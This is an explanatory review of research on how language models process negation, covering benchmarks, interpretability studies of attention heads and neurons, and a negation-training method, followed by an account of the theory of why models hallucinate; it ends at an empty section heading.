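Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found that words other than the negation strongly affected the results. BERT repeated the disliked activity in 3% of cases after "She likes to ...", 74% after "She really likes to ..." and 96% after "She really does like to ...". The positive and negative versions also differed in more than the negation. In some versions, the models often didn't repeat the activity even when the person enjoyed it, so not repeating a disliked one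 was weak evidence that the negation had affected them.

Kletz and colleagues built a stricter test out of sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ...". They kept only those where the model's top prediction repeated the verb, here "smoke", and then negated one of the two sentences, which rules that verb out. In two controls, they either negated both sentences, which makes the verb acceptable again, or added "very" before "happy", which should change nothing. Of four models, only the larger RoBERTa behaved roughly as it should. The larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls, and the smaller BERT was mostly insensitive to negation. All four still predicted the ruled-out verb in a significant number of cases.

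This design addresses both complaints because the text supplies its own context and the test checks for a single wrong answer, so it doesn't need a list of right ones. A test with a fixed set of options also avoids the problem of countless answers. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) used instructions such as "Generate an unnatural ending for the following story" and accepted several options as correct when more than one fitted. Ettinger's comparison of "bird" with "tree" avoids the problem too, but the sentences are still odd. The early results therefore overstated how completely models ignored "not", but the stricter test shows that much of the weakness was real, at least in models of BERT's generation.

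### What larger models changed

*An analysis of negation in natural language understanding corpora* (2022) found that a model can do well on general language tests without handling negation, because it can often ignore the negations and still get the right answer. Models looked weaker on tests designed to measure negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) ran such tests on GPT-3 and related models, and even tried prompts that stated that the task involved negation. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions.

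In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why larger models could handle negation worse. They wrote 1,718 negated questions with two options each. One was "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?", where "speed" was the right answer and "force" the wrong one. With a plain prompt, larger models did worse in three of the four model families tested. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, all four families improved with size.

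Zhang and colleagues treat the task as two skills: knowing the answer to the ordinary question, and noticing that the question is negated. Suppose a model knows the ordinary answer with probability q and notices the negation with probability n, and the two are independent. If it misses the negation, it is right only when it would have got the ordinary question wrong. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = n × q + (1 − n) × (1 − q)

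A small model that answers 60% of ordinary questions correctly, but answers negated questions as if the "not" were absent, scores 40% on the negated ones. A larger model that answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly but makes the same mistake scores only 10%. If the larger model handles the "not" correctly 90% of the time, its score rises to 82%. In the GPT-3 models, accuracy on ordinary questions rose steadily with size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low and then rose sharply. Better prompts and further training each made that sharp rise occur at smaller model sizes.

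The trend is probably less dramatic on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose their 100 questions from those whose positive versions larger models clearly answered better than smaller ones. Some questions were also strange, such as "Child does not want?", with "love" and "marriage" as the options. But each question had two options and one accepted answer, which avoids the problem of countless right answers.

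Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) use the term "negation blindness" in *Negation*. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, define it as answering a question correctly and then giving the same answer to its negation. One of their passages describes Jimi Hendrix setting fire to his guitar at a festival in 1967. Mistral 7B correctly answered "Jimi Hendrix" when asked who set fire to his guitar there, then gave the same answer when asked who did not. Every model was given the passage and had to answer the positive question correctly first, so ignorance can't explain these errors.

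The researchers tested four models on 3,256 examples each, in four formats. The table gives the share of all questions on which each model showed negation blindness.

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Fill the gap | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 36% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 67% | 43% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% | 34% | 53% | 26% |

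The old complaint about unnatural wording applies to the open questions, since a reader might take "Who did not set fire to his guitar?" for a typing error. The yes-or-no questions are even odder, with wordings like "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?" The multiple-choice results are harder to dismiss. If a question has four options and only one is right in the positive version, the other three are right in the negated version, so random guessing would score 75%. All four models scored lower, with GPT-3.5 at 63%, Claude at 65%, Llama at 31% and Mistral at 33%.

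Comparing models by this score needs care, because a model that gets more of the positive questions wrong has fewer chances to show negation blindness. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 scores slightly lower than Mistral, but it answered only 76% of the positive questions correctly, compared with Mistral's 91%. Among the questions each model got right in the positive form, GPT-3.5 showed negation blindness in 41% of cases and Mistral in 35%.

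Larger models did better, meaning they scored lower. In multiple choice, the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored about 31%, 37 points lower than the version with 8 billion. Training a model to reason at length before answering also helped, cutting Qwen 2.5 7B's score on open questions from 47% to 17%. Merely asking a model to think step by step was less reliable, and made GPT-3.5 slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. When three models debated their answers, they averaged 25% across the four formats, compared with 46% for a majority vote among the same models.

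These models are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones still make the mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that in 37% to 71% of cases, recent models repeat a correct answer when the prompt is negated.

Performance also depends on how a text expresses negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". A model that handles "inedible" well may therefore make mistakes with "not edible". Lee and colleagues designed their test in *Thunder-NUBench* to distinguish understanding a negated sentence from merely recognizing such surface cues.

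### "Should" and "should not"

Most of these tests have right answers, but Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested questions of judgement by giving 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and has just finished work at a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt stated either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and the model had to agree or disagree. Two other versions added the goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Each model answered each of the four versions of every dilemma 30 times, for a total of nearly 27,000 answers.

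Agreeing that he should rob the store counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing that he should not. A model with a stable view should have about the same endorsement rate for both wordings. For the four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, the rate rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not". It rose from 25% to 34% for eight American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese ones. On average, two models gave the same verdict 73% of the time with "should" and 59% with "should not". The small models may account for much of that drop, because their endorsement rate moved far from the others'.

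Elkins and Chun summarise the effect in a Negation Sensitivity Index, which is a model's highest endorsement rate across the four wordings minus its lowest. It is 0 if the rate never changes and 1 if the model always endorses under one wording and never under another. The scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for Phi-4-mini and the smallest Llama 3.2. Because some of the wordings add a goal, the index also reflects the effects of that goal, so a high score can't be attributed to "not" alone.

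The index can be high even when a model's answers don't depend on the action. A program that answered "disagree" to everything would have an endorsement rate of 0% with "should" and 100% with "should not", giving an index of 1. The small models came fairly close to this. They agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so adding "not" barely changed how often they agreed. They may have failed to process the "not", or they may have tended to disagree with any proposal, and the rates alone don't show which.

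Elkins and Chun checked their measure by having two people read 198 of the responses, including the models' written reasons. Of 102 responses that had been counted as endorsements based on agreement or disagreement alone, 39 (38%) were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed the action. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine endorsement across all models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The 77% for small models is therefore an upper limit and a poor guide to how often they favoured the action. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* nevertheless cites it as a plain endorsement rate.

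Even with the figures corrected, anyone who uses the answers has a problem, because the reasoning contradicted the stated decision in 13% of the responses that people read, and in 32% of those from the small open models. The format may have contributed by making the models state their decision before their reasons. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering had an index of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the other version.

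## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model gets a negated question wrong, the "not" may have had no effect inside the model, or other parts of the model may have outweighed its effect. The final answer looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a token. Two detailed studies from 2026 found that "not" usually has an effect, but they disagree about why it is so often too weak.

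### Layers, heads and scores

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The model keeps a vector for each token's position, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads add information copied from earlier positions to the current one. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and those before it, and copies more from tokens with more weight. The rest comes from neurons, small units that transform the vector at each position separately, so information about "not" can reach the end of a prompt only through attention heads.

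After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

Because layers add to the vector, researchers can also convert a single addition into scores that show which words it makes more or less likely. They call this the logit lens. To test whether a component matters, they switch it off or replace its output with its output from another prompt. For example, they might take one head's output for "What is the capital of Spain?" and insert it while the model processes "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the answer changes to "Madrid", that head helped the model avoid "Madrid".

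### Right direction, wrong answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open base models with about 7 billion weights each. They phrased each of 162 questions in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair was "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ..." and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", with "frog" and "dog" as the candidate answers. A model was right if it gave the correct candidate the higher logit.

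| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Pairs that shifted the right way | Negated prompts right with late heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

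The scores on negated prompts are close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a model that ignored "not" completely would do much worse, because it would choose "frog" both times and get almost every negated prompt wrong.

The fourth column compares the two prompts in each pair. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 after the positive prompt and by 1 after the negated one. The model is still wrong, but "frog" has dropped from about 400 times as probable as "dog" to less than 3 times as probable. In every model, more than 95% of prompt pairs shifted in this direction. Random pairs of words did not show the same average shift. However, the measure counts any shift, however small, and the word "indeed" in the positive prompts may cause some of the shift by making "frog" more likely.

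A negated prompt has many right answers, so a single candidate may be a poor test. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the average logits of several right answers and several wrong ones. Accuracy on negated prompts rose only to between 53% and 64%.

### The late-layer shortcut

To find what was outweighing the negation, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention heads in the later layers. They forced the heads to put all their attention on two tokens, the current one and a contentless marker at the start of the text, so that the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. At the end of a prompt, the models already placed 64% to 80% of their attention on these two tokens. Earlier research had suggested that heads attend to the first token by default when they have nothing to copy.

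They did this for every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, trying each starting point in turn. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% when they started at layer 17. The best starting point was past the middle in all six models, and switching off the later heads barely reduced accuracy on positive prompts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late heads, which they call shortcut heads, make words associated with the subject more likely, such as "frog" after "amphibian", even when the prompt rules them out. The table somewhat overstates the gains because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure those gains. About a third of negated prompts still produced wrong completions, so the shortcut explains only part of the problem.

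The shortcut seems to form early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues tested published copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. This pattern makes sense for a model that learns to predict text. The association between "amphibian" and "frog" improves predictions in many kinds of passages, while "not" helps only in combination with the words around it, which is probably harder to learn.

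### Building "not Y" and suppressing "Y"

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." correctly in two ways. It could make animals in general more likely and then make amphibians less likely, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation that directly favours other animals, such as mammals, which they call construction. Adding the separate effects of the two words would not work, because "not" can go with any concept and doesn't favour any particular animal.

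Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process "not". By about layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. In Llama, attention heads around layer 14 then carried information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, and switching them off sharply reduced accuracy. The logit lens showed that these heads made "solid" more likely for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

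To see how common this was, the researchers had another language model check the ten words that each of nine layers made most likely. It found at least one word related to the negated idea in more than 80% of examples. They also checked the words that the layers made least likely, and found words for the original concept in more than 30% of examples. They concluded that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

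The test for construction was easy to pass, since one related word among 90 was enough. The figures also measure how often each kind of evidence appeared, not how much it changed the answer, so they do not show that construction has a larger effect than suppression.

In later layers, neurons turned the constructed idea into specific answers. After a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one group of neurons made "Windows" and ".exe" more likely. The researchers looked for such groups by hand in about 20 examples and found clear ones in eight.

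*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also found that the middle layers matter most. The study used 12,000 sentence pairs to trace how GPT-2 Small, a much older model, handles negation, and found that it relies mainly on a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. The pattern held for several wordings, including "never" and "cannot", but was weaker on a test set from other researchers.

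### Repeated answers in newer models

Yoon and colleagues reported the 37% to 71% repetition rates for eight models with post-training. They made 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing test collections, which covered facts, reasoning and images. Each negated question added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The repetition rate counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form.

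Gemma 3 27B repeated its answer least often, in 37% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B most often, in 71%. The rate was 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell with size, from 61% for the version with 4 billion weights to 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, 87% to 98% of the time.

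GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, including its own. On a sample of Gemma's answers, its judgements about repetition matched the majority view of human reviewers 98% of the time.

A bigger problem, as in earlier tests, is that many of the questions are unnatural. Someone who types "What is by no means the capital of India?" may well want to know the capital. Yoon and colleagues removed 17% of the pairs for faulty grammar, ambiguity or a changed meaning, but deliberately kept those that were merely odd. The rates therefore measure how literally models follow a negation, and would probably be lower for questions people really ask.

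### From "Spain" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues use "What is not the capital of Spain?" to illustrate how a model can reach a different answer. They traced the process mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The figures below are averages over many questions where the model successfully changed its answer.

In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" moves to the words that indicate the kind of answer needed, here "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, attention heads carry it from those words and others to the end of the prompt. The direct route from "not" to the end matters very little. Replacing the information on that route moved the model only 1.3% of the way back to its original preference for "Madrid", compared with 22% for the route through "the capital of".

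Adding "not" to a question changes the vector at the end of the prompt in a similar way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each original question from the vector for its negated version, then averaged the differences. They call this average the negation signal, and the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to it. Since the signal is much the same for questions about a capital city and the colour of a shirt, it can't contain the new answer. It does help produce that answer, because subtracting the signal brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

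The signal then has three effects. Some heads reduce their attention to "Spain", so they retrieve less information about Madrid. In one head in layer 31, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9%. Other heads increase their attention to "the capital of" and make city names in general more likely. Finally, certain neurons make particular cities more likely, in this case "Paris". These neurons tend to raise the probability of the same few candidates for every question of a given kind, whichever answer the question excludes.

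The researchers tested these parts by restoring five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the original question. This moved the model 35% of the way back to its original preference, compared with 2% for randomly chosen parts. The selected parts therefore matter, but much of the effect must come from other parts of the model.

*How Language Models Compute Negation* describes a similar sequence in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Negation first combines with the words for the relation, such as "the capital of", and later layers reduce attention to the subject.

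Yoon and colleagues' evidence is weaker outside the Gemma models. At the layer they chose for detailed tests, subtracting the signal raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B. It made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B, though in that model the signal had its strongest effect at a much earlier layer.

### Comparison with people

Psychologists have long proposed that people process a negated statement by first representing the positive version and then revising it. The 1983 experiment with "A robin is not a bird" is part of this research. In this view, someone asked to name a city that is not the capital of Spain first thinks of Madrid, then rules it out. Yoon and colleagues found no such step in the models. "Not" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", but the output of the neurons that supply another city does not reliably depend on which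 city to exclude.

They did not test people themselves, and how people process negation is less settled than the contrast suggests. They cite later work in which context and the available alternatives affect a negated statement while people are still working out its meaning. Zhou and colleagues cite brain research to support the view that people construct a representation of the negated idea. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues note that telling people not to mention something can bring it to mind more easily. They argue that language models face the same difficulty, because a model must activate a concept internally to suppress it.

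### Why confidence makes repetition more likely

Yoon and colleagues tested six open models and found that, on average, the higher the probability a model had given its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the prompt was negated. The strength of this trend varied between models. By contrast, someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to exclude Madrid.

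A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" are the only options, and "not" always reduces the lead of "Madrid" by 4. If "Madrid" leads by 3 without "not", adding it puts "Paris" ahead by 1, with a 73% chance. If "Madrid" leads by 6, it stays ahead by 2, with an 88% chance. The same reduction is too small to change the answer when the model starts out more confident.

A model can also repeat its original answer when a question is negated because that answer is the one it gives most often to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" to any question about what is not a capital will often be right about Spain and wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions whose original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation with the remaining questions. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test collection, models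 changed their answer less often on these questions than on the others.

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the correction inside the model was present but weaker. The head in layer 31 reduced its attention to the subject from 38% to 17%, compared with 36% to 9% in successful cases. The researchers then strengthened the correction on 606 questions where Gemma had repeated its answer, by removing what five heads had copied from the subject and doubling the changes in the 256 neurons. This cut repetition from 100% to 58%, almost entirely because of the neurons. Similar changes in three other models cut it to between 54% and 67%.

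This shows that a stronger correction can help, but it doesn't explain why confident answers are harder to change. If those answers persisted because the model retrieved them more strongly, the heads that retrieve them should have contributed more in the failed cases. Yoon and colleagues checked four models and did not find this in any of them.

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used the link with confidence to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It compares a model's logits for the original and negated questions, then exaggerates the difference to produce a target:

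target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

The method sets β to the smallest value, from 1 up to a limit of 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as that answer had led its closest rival. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 4 for the original question, and adding "not" changes them to 8 and 6. Tripling these changes (β = 3) gives target logits of 4 for "Madrid" and 10 for "Paris", which reverses the original lead of 6. If "Paris" had started at 8, the same changes would have put "Paris" at 10 and "Madrid" at 8, which reverses the original lead of 2 with β at 1.

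The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one collection of facts and penalised changes to its answers when the questions contained no negation. On new questions from that collection, the model changed its answer in 97% of cases when the question was negated, up from 58% before training. The table gives the results for the five other collections, alongside those of three standard methods. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer of that kind.

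| Method | What it trains the model to do | Changed answers | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| Confidence-adaptive training | Make a larger correction for a more confident answer | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Give an answer taken from another question | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | Make the original answer less likely | 89% | 58% | 84% |
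| Direct Preference Optimization | Prefer another answer to the original one | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Changing a model's answer is easy if the quality of the new answer doesn't matter. Two of the standard methods often produced answers of the wrong kind, and supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a few favourite answers. The adaptive method avoided both problems, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

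The adaptive method did less for questions whose original answer was also the model's preferred alternative. In a separate breakdown, it raised the share of changed answers in this group from 34% to 40%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 19%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results, since the adaptive method reached only 67% in the other group, well below its 85% average. The pattern still suggests that stronger correction does not remove a model's preference for particular answers. The researchers tested the method on only one model.

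### Two explanations for the same failure

Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides a working negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues blame the mechanism itself, because its correction can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude.

The two studies also differ on how much suppression matters. Zhou and colleagues found more evidence of construction than of suppression. But when Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes in the selected neurons, the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the new answer fell by 1.1. The new answer became more likely relative to the original only because the original's probability fell much further, which suggests that the effect came mostly from suppression.

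The tasks may explain part of this difference. A model has to avoid a whole group to name an animal that is not an amphibian, and an idea such as "mammal" helps it do that. It only has to avoid Madrid to name a city that is not the capital of Spain, so a constructed "not Y" is less useful there. The studies also used different models, with Zhou and colleagues testing base models and Yoon and colleagues testing assistants.

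The explanations may overlap. A late head that makes "frog" more likely after "amphibian" resembles one that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain". Zhou and colleagues would call it a shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues would say that "not" didn't weaken it enough. But removing what five such heads copied from the subject only reduced repetition in Gemma 3 12B from 100% to 95%, so these heads alone can't explain most of its failures. Nobody has yet run both sets of tests on the same models and questions.

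Both studies imply that a model given a prompt such as "A mushroom that is not edible is ..." probably represents the "not" internally, even if the next word it produces names an edible mushroom. Evidence that a model represents a negation internally is therefore not enough to show that its answer will be consistent with that negation.

### Models that reason before answering

These experiments traced how a model moves from a prompt to an answer without writing any reasoning first. Many current models do reason first, which could change the result. Yoon and colleagues do not state which reasoning settings they used for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the GPT-5.6 models use a medium level of reasoning by default. Claude Sonnet 5 also reasons by default, and developers can turn reasoning off for either model. If Yoon and colleagues used the default settings,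 both models could have reasoned before answering, and their repetition rates of 52% and 40% would be more worrying than if reasoning had been off.

Even an instruction to answer directly would not have guaranteed a direct answer. When Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time (*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, 2026).

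Reasoning seems to reduce errors of this kind, as it did for the small Qwen model that Kim, Koo and Lim tested. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on complicated sentences, some of which described implausible events. A model that relies on familiar associations should do worse on the implausible ones. On easy questions about the most complicated sentences, reasoning raised accuracy by 49 points when the events were implausible and by 14 points when they were plausible. On hard questions, Claude still got only about 60% right.

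Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is among the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as a low-cost model, roughly equivalent to the "nano" versions of earlier GPT-5 models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* now lists Sonnet 5 as a legacy model. Some of the companies' stronger models always reason before answering. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra.

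These models can write "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need a different city" before they answer. Later predictions can then use the excluded answer, which could supply the step that Yoon and colleagues found missing. But writing "Madrid" could also make the model more likely to repeat it. The strongest models probably repeat excluded answers less often than Luna and Sonnet 5 did, but neither study measured the difference.

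## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods with confidence?

A model can also give a wrong answer to a plain question that contains no negation. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

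False statements in the training text are only part of the reason models state falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can train only on true text, fit it well, and still produce falsehoods at a predictable minimum rate. They expect errors in real training text to raise that rate.

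### Valid texts and errors

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. For an invented person, Anna Berg, whose birthday is 4 May, "Anna Berg was born on 4 May" is valid, and the same sentence with any of the other 364 dates is an error. "I don't know when Anna Berg was born" is also valid, because it gives no false date.

The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives every error a probability of zero. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts. Its error rate is the total probability p̂ gives to errors, which is how often a text sampled from the model would be false.

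A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting its training documents. A model that copied p perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training text. The proof therefore has to show why ordinary training produces models that do make errors.

### The "is it valid?" task

Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with the easier task of judging it. The judging task is to label each item in a set "valid" or "error", where half of the items are real texts drawn from p and the other half are errors picked at random.

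Any language model can be scored on this quiz without special training, because it gives every text a probability. An item counts as labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of errors in the set, and as "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items labeled wrongly.

Suppose the training text never mentions Anna Berg's birthday. Ignoring "I don't know" for now, a model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half of the quiz, so the misclassification rate is 50%.

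### Theorem 1

The main theorem links the two tasks. For any model, and any training distribution without errors,

error rate ≥ 2 × m − V/E − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | The misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" quiz | 0.10 |
| V/E | The number of valid texts divided by the number of errors | 2/364 = 0.0055 |
| δ | The calibration gap: the share of the model's own text that lies above the threshold 1/E, compared with the share of real text that does | 0.01 |

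In the example, each person has two valid texts, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors. The error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01 = 0.1845, so a model that judges texts correctly nine times out of ten still produces falsehoods at least 18.45% of the time when it writes.

For Anna Berg's unseen birthday, the bound is nearly exact. With m at 0.5, one valid date, 364 wrong dates and no calibration gap, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random has an error rate of 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

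The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the quiz. One is to give an error too much probability. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, but a model that fails this way writes it with probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the quiz.

The model may instead give valid text too little probability. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. Real text is half of the quiz, so this adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A model with no calibration gap also puts 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, since there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E. In the birthday example they take at most 0.55%, so at least 29.45% goes to errors. The model has learned that documents of this kind give dates, so it gives dates, and nearly all the available dates are false.

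### Why training keeps the calibration gap small

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and training with cross-entropy loss tends to make it small. Suppose 40% of real text lies above the threshold but the model puts only 30% of its probability there. Scaling up the probabilities of all those texts until they total 40%, and scaling down the rest, would lower the average loss by 0.023 per text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the gap between the two percentages, is exactly the slope of the loss in this direction. δ is therefore zero at a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

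Even a model that knew nothing and gave every plausible text the same probability would be calibrated in this sense. Izzo's comparison of Pythia with its training corpus found that real base models match the frequencies of some strings far better than others, but the theorem requires only one total to match.

The theorem allows a model to never err if its calibration gap, δ, is large. If 5% of real texts say "I don't know" and a model says nothing else, its gap is 0.95, and the theorem doesn't imply that it must make any errors. The model would state no falsehoods, but it would do terribly in pretraining because it gives almost no probability to the other 95% of documents. A model that only recites its training text would likewise give almost no probability to new documents.

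### Facts that appear once

A further theorem in the *Nature* paper applies this to arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so there is no pattern to learn. Roughly, a base model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of a person's birthday, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

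The share is a fraction of statements, not of people. If five of ten statements give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different private individuals, the share is 2 in 10, even though half of the people appear only once.

The proof uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the obituaries in an archive name someone who appears nowhere else in it, about a fifth of the next batch will probably name people who aren't in the archive at all. The guaranteed errors are about these missing people. The proof doesn't assume that the model forgets facts it has seen once, and a model could well remember a birthday from a single obituary.

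The full statement has some correction terms. With s for the share of facts seen once, N for the number of training examples and E now for the number of wrong answers to each question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term matters for small collections. With s at 20%, E at 364 and no calibration gap, the rule guarantees no minimum error rate for 10,000 examples. The guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion, so "at least 20%" describes a very large corpus. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model can get close to this limit. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so nobody can make the rule much stronger in this setting. They add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the predicted relationship.

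### Capitals, spelling and book titles

Capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, since nothing about the word "Australia" leads to "Canberra", but they appear many times in the training text. The share of capitals seen only once is close to zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get any wrong, and in practice models rarely do. Spelling is easy because it has patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad without having seen every sentence in which a word might occur.

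References to books and articles fit the rule less well. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. That should make errors rare, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so other causes can add to it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

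Repetition in the training text may still help a model give real references. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when the questions were about science with a broad consensus. The article treats this as isolated evidence, and topics with a consensus may differ from others in ways besides how often people cite the main papers.

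Some errors come from the design of the model. The word "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but when asked for the count, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other assistants gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The fact is not obscure, but these models process text as tokens, which often span several letters, rather than as individual letters.

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for "poisonous" versus "edible", because with one valid answer and one error, V/E is 1 and the guaranteed minimum error rate vanishes. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same design could reach. A trigram model, an old type, predicts each word from the two before it. "The death cap mushroom is" and "The field mushroom is" both end in "mushroom is", so the model must give "poisonous" the same probability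 after both. Death caps are deadly and field mushrooms are edible, so if the two openings are equally common, the model is wrong half of the time, however much text it trains on. Today's models use far more context and avoid this particular failure.

### From missing text to "innovation"

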